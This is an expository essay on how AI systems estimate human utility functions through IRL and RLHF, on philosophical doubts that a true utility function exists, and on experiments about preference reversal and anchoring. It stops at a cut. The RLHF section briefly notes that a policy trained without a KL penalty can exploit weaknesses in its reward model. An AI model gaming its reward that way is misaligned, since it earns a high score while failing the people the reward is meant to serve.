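# The true human utility function and an AI system's learned approximation of it

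## The true function, the behaviour it produces and the learned approximation

Many AI systems, such as route planners and chatbots, need some measure of which outcomes are better for their users, but programmers can rarely write that measure down in full. Instead, the systems often learn it from evidence, such as people's choices or their answers when asked to compare two options. The result is an estimate of a *utility function*, which ranks outcomes by how much a person wants them.

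A system can score very well on its estimate of a person's utility function while serving the person badly, because the estimate can differ from the function itself. The *true utility function*, U, ranks outcomes by how much the person or people concerned really want them, though some philosophers doubt that such a function exists. The person's *behaviour* is what an observer can see. The *learned approximation*, Û, which researchers also call the *proxy*, is the function that a system infers from behaviour or feedback and then uses in place of U.

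*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an everyday example. Alice's AI assistant learns her preferences by watching her choices. Given a choice of ice cream or vegetables, she takes the vegetables. She may enjoy them more, or she may dislike their taste but care about her health and believe they are better for it. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice fits both explanations, so the assistant could mistake a means for an end by inferring that she enjoys vegetables when she eats them for her health.

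One gap is between U and the behaviour. Alice may be wrong about which food is healthier, or too tired to think about it, so her choice does not serve what she wants. A second gap is between the behaviour and Û. Even if Alice never made a mistake, the assistant could misread her because it had seen too few dinners or started from a false assumption about how she chooses.

### Terms and notation

Suppose that Alice's true utility, counting both taste and health, is 3 for a healthy ice cream, 2 for vegetables and 1 for ordinary ice cream. These numbers are enough to describe her utility for a single dinner. Describing a longer sequence of events takes a few more concepts, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates with a thermostat. The *state* is the current temperature of the room. An *action* turns the heater on or off. The *reward function*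 gives 1 point at each step when the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state, such as "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise".

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write R(s, a, s′) for the reward of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Adding up the rewards gives the utility of a whole course of events:

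U = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expected total of a policy π, written J(π), is the average utility of the courses of events the policy leads to.

*Regret* is the amount of true utility that one loses by following a given policy instead of the best available one:

Regret(π) = (highest J that any policy achieves) − J(π)

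Both terms use the true reward function. If there is a healthy ice cream in the freezer and the assistant serves vegetables, the regret is 3 − 2 = 1 for that dinner.

The theory treats a person's behaviour as a policy too, the rule that gives what she would do in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between what a person wants and what she does a *planner*. It holds all of her rationality and all of her biases. With this term the whole chain takes four lines:

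1. Alice has a true utility function, U.
2. Her behaviour is π = planner(U).
3. The system computes Û = inference(π).
4. The system takes the available action with the highest Û.

The inference in the third line inverts the planner, so it requires an assumption about what the planner is. This assumption is the *behavioural model*, which researchers call *misspecified* when it is false. Skalse and Abate expect some misspecification in nearly every application, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

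### Two standard models of choice

The simplest behavioural model is perfect rationality, under which a person always takes the best action. A single slip contradicts it. Many researchers therefore assume *Boltzmann rationality*, also known as noisy rationality: better options are more likely, but every option has some chance. For a single decision, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives the rule as

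P(a) proportional to exp(β R(a))

where β, the rationality parameter, is zero or more. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to perfect rationality. For a series of decisions, the formula replaces R(a) with the total reward that the person can expect if she takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. The rule describes someone who cannot fully optimise. It does not describe someone who is still finding out what she likes, and a theorist who wants to cover that case has to add a separate assumption about how she learns.

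The second model covers comparisons between two options, and it dates from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If option i has score rᵢ and option j has score rⱼ, then

P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. Alice's vegetables have a score of 2 and ordinary ice cream has a score of 1, so she picks the vegetables with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. With β = 3, the probability would be 0.95.

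An assistant runs the same formula in reverse. If it sees Alice take the vegetables at 73 dinners out of 100, it computes a difference in score of log(73/27), or about 1. It cannot recover the scores themselves, because scores of 102 and 101 would produce the same choices as 2 and 1. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that in general comparisons identify only differences in reward. The estimated difference also depends on β. If the assistant assumes Alice is twice as careful, the same 73 dinners fit a difference of 0.5, so its estimate of how much she cares depends partly on the β it assumed.

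A more serious limitation, which Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, is that a fixed β treats human mistakes as uniform noise, while many real mistakes are biased in one direction. Their example is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's Linda problem. After reading about a woman with a history of activism, most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true. Random slips average out over many observations, but under the Boltzmann rule a mistake that most people make looks exactly like a preference. If Alice were wrong about vegetables and health, observing more dinners would make the assistant more confident in the wrong conclusion.

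### How a system obtains an approximation

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting from a reward function and searching by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows how close it is to methods that econometricians developed independently. One widely used version begins with a guess at the reward function and computes how a noisily rational person with that function would behave. It then compares the predicted totals of chosen features (for a driver, perhaps distance or hills) with those in the demonstrations, and adjusts the guess until they match. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is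 in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. However, a function can fit the behaviour well without being the true one. For example, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability always fits the behaviour perfectly, but the resulting function generally differs from the true one. When several reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well, however much of it one sees, the condition is called *partial identifiability*.

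*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which learns from comparisons, is the usual source of a learned approximation in language-model training. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and use the judgements to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer a single score. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the judgements as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The penalty is 0.31 when the answer people chose leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point, so training pushes the scores towards the order that people gave. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the second step used 33,000 prompts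 and the third 31,000. Leading models now go through many more training stages, including RLHF.

Developers usually restrain the third step. The language model is the policy here, and they penalise it for moving away from a *reference policy*, typically the model as it stood after the first step. They measure the movement by *KL divergence*:

KL(π, π_ref) = sum over answers y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

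KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and the trained policy gives one of them nine times in ten, it is about 0.37. Training then maximises the expected score minus τ × KL, where a large τ keeps the model near its starting point and a small τ lets it move further away to raise the score. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model and not improve at all. KL divergence therefore also serves as a rough gauge of *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard a system searches for outcomes that score well on the approximation.

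### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, devised a problem to test whether enough data would close both gaps. He assumes a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power. The task is to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considers it wide open.

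The table includes Alice's mistakes. A system that holds it can predict her perfectly and, as Armstrong and Mindermann observe of an agent in that position, has nothing left to learn by watching her. If it acts on its prediction, it chooses the meal Alice would choose, even on the evenings when she is wrong about her health. Christiano writes that perfect accuracy leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than Alice, the system needs a model of her errors, because the table does not mark which choices express what she wants and which are mistakes. This is why Christiano treats the error model as the core of the problem.

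The system also cannot find the right error model in the usual way, by choosing the one that predicts best, because "Alice wants vegetables and chooses well" and "Alice wants ice cream and chooses badly" can yield exactly the same table. Armstrong and Mindermann proved an impossibility theorem along these lines. Christiano allows two exceptions. A system that only has to match a human expert can tolerate the expert's mistakes. And in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, people behave rationally enough for a simple error model to work. He doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company.

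This argument threatens *ambitious value learning*, which Rohin Shah describes in *What is ambitious value learning?* as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. The function must capture what humans care about well enough for the system to exceed human performance. Much work on IRL is less ambitious and would at best match the people it imitates. Shah regards ambitious value learning with unlimited data and computing power as the same problem as Christiano's. Unlimited data means that the system may place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of her life so far, and see what she does. In practice there would be further problems, such as the system acting on Û before Û has settled, or meeting situations unlike those that produced the data.

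One commenter on Shah's essay proposed a way round the problem, in which the system would first learn only how a person wants her life to go while she works out her values, and would then infer her full utility function from the lives she prefers. Shah replied that this too contains an error model, namely that people can be mistaken about anything except how they want their lives to go. He thought this model was better than most and possibly good enough, but it could still be false. His reply seems right. Every proposal of this sort assumes something about human error, so the disagreement should be about how wrong the assumption can be before the results suffer, which is a more tractable question.

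### Error in the estimate and harm from optimising it

The size of an error in Û is a poor guide to the harm it does. Suppose one assistant believes Alice likes all ice cream equally, while another has her tastes right except that it wrongly believes she intensely dislikes ordinary ice cream. All three foods are in the house.

| | Healthy ice cream | Vegetables | Ordinary ice cream | Largest error | Regret per dinner |
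|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility, U | 3 | 2 | 1 | | |
| First assistant's Û | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second assistant's Û | 3 | 2 | −50 | 51 | 0 |

The first assistant serves vegetables every night, and Alice loses a point each time. The second makes an error 25 times as large, but she loses nothing because it would never have served ordinary ice cream anyway. If the healthy ice cream runs out, the first assistant's error also becomes harmless.

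The same distinction applies to RLHF. Developers fit a reward model to predict comparisons but then use it to train an agent. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), this mismatch may lead to suboptimal policies. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which errors matter during training. A high score for a bad answer is harmful, since training can steer the model towards it. A wrong score for an answer that the model almost never gives is usually benign. Some errors help. A mediocre answer that the model gives often can hold up training for a long time, and scoring it too low steers the model past it. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt. Shang and colleagues also ran experiments with real language models. The standard measure of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons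 in which it puts the better answer first. Measures that weighted each error by its likely harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ranking accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

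## Philosophical arguments over whether a true human utility function exists

Regret and error in Û make sense only if Alice has a true utility function. Because Alice is fictional, we can stipulate that her utilities are 3, 2 and 1. For a real person, some fact about that person would have to make those numbers right and others wrong, and philosophers and economists disagree about what that fact could be.

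Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things an AI system might try to satisfy. A person's *revealed preferences* are the ones her behaviour shows. Her *informed* or *ideal preferences* are the ones she would have if she were rational and knew the facts. Her *interests* are what is objectively good for her. *Values* concern what she or her society believes morally ought to happen. If Alice smokes every evening, her behaviour reveals a preference for smoking. She might or might not keep that preference if she thought clearly about the risks. Smoking is against her interests either way, and whether she may smoke near her neighbour's baby is a question of values. A utility function could describe any of these, so two people who talk about Alice's "true" function may mean different things.

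### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows

Many researchers expect people to have a utility function of some kind because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between gambles, and a sure outcome counts as a gamble with probability 1. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list its four axioms:

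- *Completeness*: the person can rank any two gambles, if only as equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: her preferences vary smoothly as the probabilities change.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she still does when both come with the same fixed chance of getting C instead.

For anyone who satisfies all four, there is a function u such that she prefers gamble A to gamble B exactly when

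expected u(A) > expected u(B)

The theorem also gives the numbers a meaning. Suppose healthy ice cream has a utility of 3 and ordinary ice cream has a utility of 1. Alice can choose either vegetables for certain or a gamble that yields healthy ice cream with probability p and ordinary ice cream otherwise. If she is indifferent at p = 0.5, vegetables have a utility of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. If she is indifferent only at p = 0.8, they have a utility of 2.6. The values 3 and 1 are arbitrary, like the numbers a temperature scale assigns to the freezing and boiling points of water.

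However, the theorem applies only to people who satisfy its axioms, and in experiments many people do not. Even if Alice satisfies them, the theorem shows only that she chooses as if she were maximising u, which she could do without ever having weighed a probability. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that expected utility theory roughly fits people's choices but does not describe the reasoning behind them. An AI system that takes u to be the cause of Alice's behaviour may therefore make mistakes in situations where that fit fails.

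A function that fits a person's behaviour need not be the true one, as the earlier example of log-probability rewards showed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. Defining U as any function that has its maximum at the best course of action available to a person would be circular, because U was supposed to supply the ranking that determines which action is best.

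Some theorists defend the axioms as requirements of rationality because anyone who breaks them can lose money for nothing. If Alice preferred vegetables to ice cream, ice cream to fruit and fruit to vegetables, she would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the food she started with, three pence poorer. This is a good argument against circular preferences, but it works less well for completeness. Suppose a woman can stay in a democracy, where she is likely to be poor, or move to a richer country where she would have no political rights. She may prefer neither and yet not regard them as equal, since a small bonus on one side would not decide it for her. A trader could try to exploit her by getting her to swap staying (A) for moving (B), and later B for staying on slightly worse terms (A−). She never accepts anything she likes less than what she holds, but she ends up with A− when she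 could have kept A.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that a person with incomplete preferences can protect herself from exploitation by refusing any offer that is worse than something she has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a rational agent need not have complete preferences, and so need not have a utility function. A drawback of Thornley's policy is that what she should choose now depends on what she turned down before, but that is an odd reason to insist that she must already have a complete ranking of her options.

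### Preferences revealed in choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on observed choices, without reference to the consumer's mental states. In the doctrine that grew out of this, *revealed preference*, a person's true utility function U is the function that fits her choices. Her behaviour then cannot fall short of U, so this definition removes one of the two gaps between U and the AI system's learned approximation, Û.

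The doctrine has practical appeal. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) sets out the premises that standard economics uses to infer welfare from choice: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, our judgements follow coherent and stable preferences, and those preferences guide our choices. An economist who accepts these premises can find out whether a woman called Norma is better off with a salad than a sandwich just by asking which she would choose.

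Gabriel gives several reasons not to let an AI system treat such preferences as authoritative. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. Some of their preferences concern how other people should live, and some are malicious. Their everyday choices reveal little about what they would want in an emergency. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than others. An assistant that learned from these people's choices would learn to offer them little.

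The doctrine of revealed preference also has an internal problem, because inconsistent choices do not reveal a single utility function. Researchers who use a Boltzmann model have already abandoned the doctrine, because they treat some of a person's choices as mistakes relative to a preference that the person did not act on.

### The inner rational agent

The obvious repair is to define U by what Alice would choose if she made no mistakes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use this standard in *Nudge*, which describes bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the term *preference purification* for the attempt to recover such preferences from actual choices.

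Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal in which a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about health risks, but the answers conflict. The doctor fits a psychological model in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. She then replaces the distortions with neutral values and chooses according to what remains. An AI system that assumes a planner and works back to U follows the same procedure.

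According to Infante and colleagues, this procedure assumes an *inner rational agent*, a perfectly consistent chooser inside a faulty psychological shell. They test the idea with Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is nearer the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a vast memory and all available information. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. This knowledge ranks the two only if there is a correct way to weigh health against pleasure, and nobody has given a reason to think there always is one. Without it, SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Correcting all of Joe's errors might therefore leave his choices just as dependent on how the food is arranged.

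Infante and colleagues argue, using an argument from the economist Michael Bacharach, that such choices need not be inconsistent. Joe's choices conflict if the outcomes are "cake" and "fruit", but not if "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" are different outcomes. Decision theory alone does not determine which description is right. Hausman's account of preference can, since it allows sound reasoning to rule out the position on the counter as irrelevant. But Hausman does not claim that sound reasoning must rank every pair of options, as purification would require.

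Infante and colleagues accept that people can make mistakes. Someone who pays more than she needs to for identical electricity has made one, because the options can be ranked objectively by price. Cake and fruit have no such ranking, and even careful reflection may not supply one. When the statistician Leonard Savage discovered that his own choices between gambles violated his axioms, he redescribed the gambles, reconsidered his preferences and reversed one of his choices. Infante and colleagues do not object to this, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to remove the conflict.

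### Replies from behavioural welfare economics

Bernheim responds by treating "true preferences" as a fiction, though one that may be useful in a model. He thinks that people combine the many aspects of their experience into an overall verdict only when a choice or a question requires one, and that the weight they give each aspect can change with the context. He still allows for mistakes, by distinguishing people's judgements about what they ultimately care about from their judgements about how to get it. For example, Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She likes bananas best, and takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding them. If she looked inside, she would take the apples. Her mistake is about what the box contains, and an observer can identify it without correcting her taste in fruit.

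Bernheim and another economist, Antonio Rangel, had earlier developed a two-step method. An economist using it first discards choices that rest on mistakes of this kind. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the price Norma will accept for a mug varies between $3 and $5 depending on how the question is put, Bernheim doesn't try to resolve the conflict. In his view, the mug is worth between $3 and $5 to her, and there is no more precise value to discover.

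Whether this escapes the objection depends on what the remaining choices are evidence of. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, poses a dilemma. If purified preferences are actual mental states, then everyone who chooses inconsistently acts against her own better judgement, which is hard to believe. If they are only the preferences she would have under better conditions, they may not be hers in the relevant sense. For example, a person who knew everything in print might not want to read, but that doesn't justify taking away her books now.

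Thoma's solution is to base the standard on a person's desires about features of the options, such as taste, health and cost. Choices can serve these desires well or badly, so they can be mistaken by the person's own standards. Since the desires may be too vague to rank every option, Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel's incomplete ranking fits them, while a complete ranking would add precision that the desires lack. An adviser who relied on that added precision might override a choice that wasn't against the person's interests.

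*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a version of purification that relies on structural rationality, roughly how well a person's attitudes fit together, and so does not assume an inner agent with its own process of reasoning. Hausman also answered the critique, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. In their original critique, they propose a compromise they call *regularisation*. An economist who models unemployment has to assign one home address to people who have two or none, but nobody takes it to be their hidden true address. Similarly, the doctor could fit a consistent utility function to the patient's answers as a convenient simplification.

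Bernheim, Thoma, and Infante and colleagues disagree less than they appear to, since all deny that Joe must have a complete ranking of cake and fruit hidden behind his choices. For an AI system, the practical difference is how it uses the part of Û that goes beyond the evidence. The system may reasonably overrule Joe if that part is a discovery about him, but a simplification would not justify doing so.

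### Idealised reflection

SuperReasoner has better information and more self-control than Joe, but he has not changed as a person. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), proposes a standard that allows for such change. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but in fact he hates Steve, and he also hopes to become a person who does not hate. If the murder would horrify a Fred without the hatred, Yudkowsky does not count it as part of Fred's volition.

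*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) extends this to humanity. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had developed further in each other's company. A system would act on it only where the extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong:

- *Spread*: the extrapolation does not settle on one answer.
- *Muddle*: a person's wishes contradict each other, as when he would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he did not.
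- *Distance*: the result is so far from the person's present views that he would need a long education to accept it, or could not understand it at all.

All three weaken reasons to act more than reasons to hold back. If our remote descendants would probably value cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, Yudkowsky thinks this might justify protecting cheesecakes but not filling our lives with them. When there is too much spread and muddle, an early system should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

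The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that Yudkowsky considered his essay on the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it was published. It also lists as a main problem that human values may not converge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, answers that if people would agree that nobody should destroy them but not about pizza toppings, the system should prevent the destruction and leave the toppings alone. It adds that if they would agree on nothing, the designers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate. The first part of this answer is sensible. The second protects the proposal from contrary evidence, because any widespread disagreement would be blamed on the method of extrapolation rather than on the assumption that people would agree.

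Choosing the method of extrapolation is also difficult. Arbital acknowledges that terms such as "know more" seem value-laden. Someone has to decide which changes in Fred are growth and which are damage, and two reasonable decisions could lead to different Freds. Yudkowsky would let people's own wishes about extrapolation settle this, but the system would already need some way to read those wishes. The target CEV describes might therefore exist for some questions and not for others, and no amount of data on present behaviour could confirm that a system had hit it.

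### A function built from partial preferences

In his research agenda, Stuart Armstrong assumes that human preferences are a jumble and tries to work out how to make a utility function from them. The basic unit is the *partial preference*, a simple judgement that one thing is better than another, together with the mental model the person was using when they made it. Alice may judge vegetables better than ice cream when thinking about her health, and the opposite when thinking about her birthday. She also has *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about her preferences, such as a wish to worry less about food.

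According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the procedure sorts these judgements by level and combines them from the top down. It revises its method after each level and eventually produces a utility function over whole histories of the world. Alice's wish to worry less would thus help determine how much her worries about ice cream should count.

The agenda does not assume that a consistent function already exists, so it avoids positing an inner rational agent. However, the function it produces depends on the rules used to synthesize it. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the AI system as doing most of the inference, while people must supply the right assumptions, definitions, learning methods and process of synthesis. Suppose that one set of rules gives Alice's birthday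 judgements a tenth of the total weight and another gives them half. Her meta-preferences may rule out one of these. If they do not, Alice has two equally good "true" functions, and designers must choose between them for reasons unrelated to her.

### Welfare and values

A perfect account of what Alice prefers might still not describe what is good for her. In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen argued that economists had treated the two as the same. A person can act from *commitment*, as when she does what she thinks is right even though another option would leave her better off. A function fitted to her choices would then count the act as a gain in her own welfare.

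Hausman draws a related conclusion. He defines a preference as a comparison that includes everything the person considers relevant, which may include her duties and other people's needs. Infante and colleagues report that, in his view, satisfying preferences does not constitute well-being, even when the preferences are informed and rational. Preferences are usually good evidence of well-being because people usually want what they reasonably expect to benefit them. They are not good evidence when people have false beliefs or knowingly sacrifice themselves.

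If U is welfare, an assistant needs another source of evidence. Asking people how happy they are is an unreliable substitute. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norma says at a party that she would be happier with wine than with soda, but she takes the soda because she has to drive home. Bernheim prefers choice as a guide because economists then don't have to settle what well-being consists of. Gabriel is more optimistic and thinks people broadly agree on its core elements, such as health, shelter and relationships.

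Gabriel does not think interests alone are enough, however, because it may be in someone's interest to steal. He argues that AI should follow principles that combine a person's instructions and interests with moral limits. In practice, such a system would align with people's beliefs about value, so building it would not require settling whether moral facts exist. But people hold different beliefs, and Gabriel thinks the main task is to find a fair way to choose principles despite this disagreement. Even a fully accurate estimate of Alice's utility function would not provide a fair way to choose them.

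### The case against matching preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the whole project of making an AI system's utility function match a person's. A preference in the economist's sense is only a ranking of one option above another, without the reasons for it. In their alternative model, a person *evaluates* the options under separate concepts, such as honesty or health, then *commensurates* these evaluations by weighing them against each other as far as she can, and finally *decides*. Knowing the evaluations helps in a new situation because her reasons may still apply when her old comparisons do not.

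Weighing values can also fail to produce a complete ranking of the options, and a system whose Û ranks every option would hide this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that such a system might steer people towards the career or form of society it ranked highest before they had formed any preference of their own. They therefore want utility functions used only for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade off their values. They think a general assistant should instead follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people affected.

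Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' criticism of complete rankings is persuasive, and Bernheim and Thoma reach similar conclusions on other grounds. But their alternative still requires learning what someone wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe helpfulness as estimating another agent's goals and judging whether an action served them. An assistant that meets the standards of its role still has to estimate what Alice is trying to do, and it can still be wrong about her, though it would have less reason to pursue the estimated goal above all else.

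### What counts as an error on each view

| If U is … | Û is wrong when … | Can behaviour expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | it mispredicts her choices | Yes, given enough choices |
| Informed preference | it copies her mistakes or "corrects" choices that were not mistakes | Only with a separate account of mistakes |
| The result of ideal reflection | it departs from what she would come to want | No, because nobody has reflected that far |
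| A synthesis of partial preferences | it departs from what the chosen rules would produce | Only in part, because she did not choose the rules |
| Welfare | it promotes what she wants at the expense of her good | Only where her choices track her good |
| An incomplete ranking | it contradicts a settled preference or ranks options that she has not ranked | In part, because indecision can look like a tie |

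The incomplete ranking requires the largest change to the usual theory. Suppose that Alice chooses vegetables on 50 of 100 evenings and ice cream on the rest. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, an assistant infers that the two have equal utility and predicts that adding a sauce worth 0.5 units of utility to the vegetables would raise her choice of them to 62 percent. If she has no settled way to weigh health against pleasure, the sauce might make no difference. The assistant could learn from this that its utility function compared the two options more precisely than her preferences do.

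Regret can still be defined in a weaker form. One can describe an undecided Alice by a set of utility functions, one for each way of weighing her values that she has not ruled out, and count something as a definite loss only if it is a loss under every function in the set.

| | Vegetables | Ice cream | Burnt toast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health weighs more | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Pleasure weighs more | 1 | 3 | 0 |

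Serving burnt toast is a mistake under both functions. Serving vegetables lowers her utility by 2 points under one and not at all under the other, so the regret has no single value. Similarly, Norma's choices could show that an assistant was wrong to sell her mug for $2, but not that it was wrong to value the mug at $4.

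## Experiments on human choice and on inferring rewards from it

A system that learns from people's choices needs those choices to reflect the same utility function each time, apart from random errors. Psychologists and economists have found several ways in which people's choices depart from this pattern. Computer scientists have tested how much these departures affect inference by running inference methods on choosers with known biases.

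### Choices and prices that disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets with roughly equal expected winnings. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later priced each bet on its own. Someone with a single utility function should ask a higher price for the bet she chose, but many people chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher.

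| | People | Type of price | Reversals among safe-bet choices | Reversals among long-shot choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets | 173 | Selling | 83% | 6% |
| Imaginary bets | 66 | Buying | 51% | 27% |
| Real bets | 14 | Selling | 56% | 11% |

Some reversals with buying prices are consistent with utility theory, because paying for a bet changes what the buyer stands to win, but reversals with selling prices, where the effect was strongest, are not. In the experiment with real bets, people could win up to $8. They answered every question three times, and before each final answer the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider.

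Random errors do not explain the pattern. Suppose a share p of people's true preferences favour the safe bet, and people make errors with one fixed probability when choosing and another when pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic solved the resulting equations for p(1 − p) and got values between 0.27 and 0.32. Since p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, no value of p fits the data. A Boltzmann model with one utility function would have the same problem.

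Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The experiment with buying prices supports this. Across its 49 pairs of bets, the difference in possible losses strongly predicted which bet people chose (correlation 0.82) but did not affect their prices. The ratio of the prizes predicted which bet they priced higher (0.55) but not which they chose (−0.03). An assistant would therefore infer that these people cared about losses if it learned from their choices, but about prizes if it learned from their prices.

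Some people regarded their reversals as mistakes. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 people who had played for money, and six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after hearing how a trader could exploit them by selling them the long shot at their own price, swapping it for the safe bet and buying that back for less. The other two refused to change anything. A transcript by Lichtenstein and Slovic records a student who chose the safe bet three times, though he priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

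Preference reversal has replicated well. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reported it among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, and David Grether and Charles Plott brought it to other economists' attention in 1979.

### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. The students said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay for it. A random device could turn either answer into a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer carefully.

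| Average maximum price | Lowest fifth of numbers | Highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |

The students' prices depended on an irrelevant number, but their rankings were stable. More than 95 percent of them valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a wide range of acceptable prices, settle on one almost arbitrarily and then keep later answers consistent with it. For example, a student who has agreed to pay $25 for the average wine will price the rare wine above $25.

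Unfamiliarity with the product does not seem to be the reason. In a second experiment, 132 people heard a 30-second screech and then said how much money they would need to hear it again. Those first asked about a payment of 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, and those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40 cents, even though both groups knew what the noise was like.

This kind of arbitrariness would be hard for a learning system to detect. A utility function could fit one student's prices very well, but with a different social security number the student would have given different prices, and a different function would have fitted those equally well. However, the size of the effect is doubtful. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes a laboratory replication that found very weak effects on the prices of goods and none on the prices of lotteries, so the threefold differences in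 the original experiment are probably unusual.

### Whether people accept the axiom they violate

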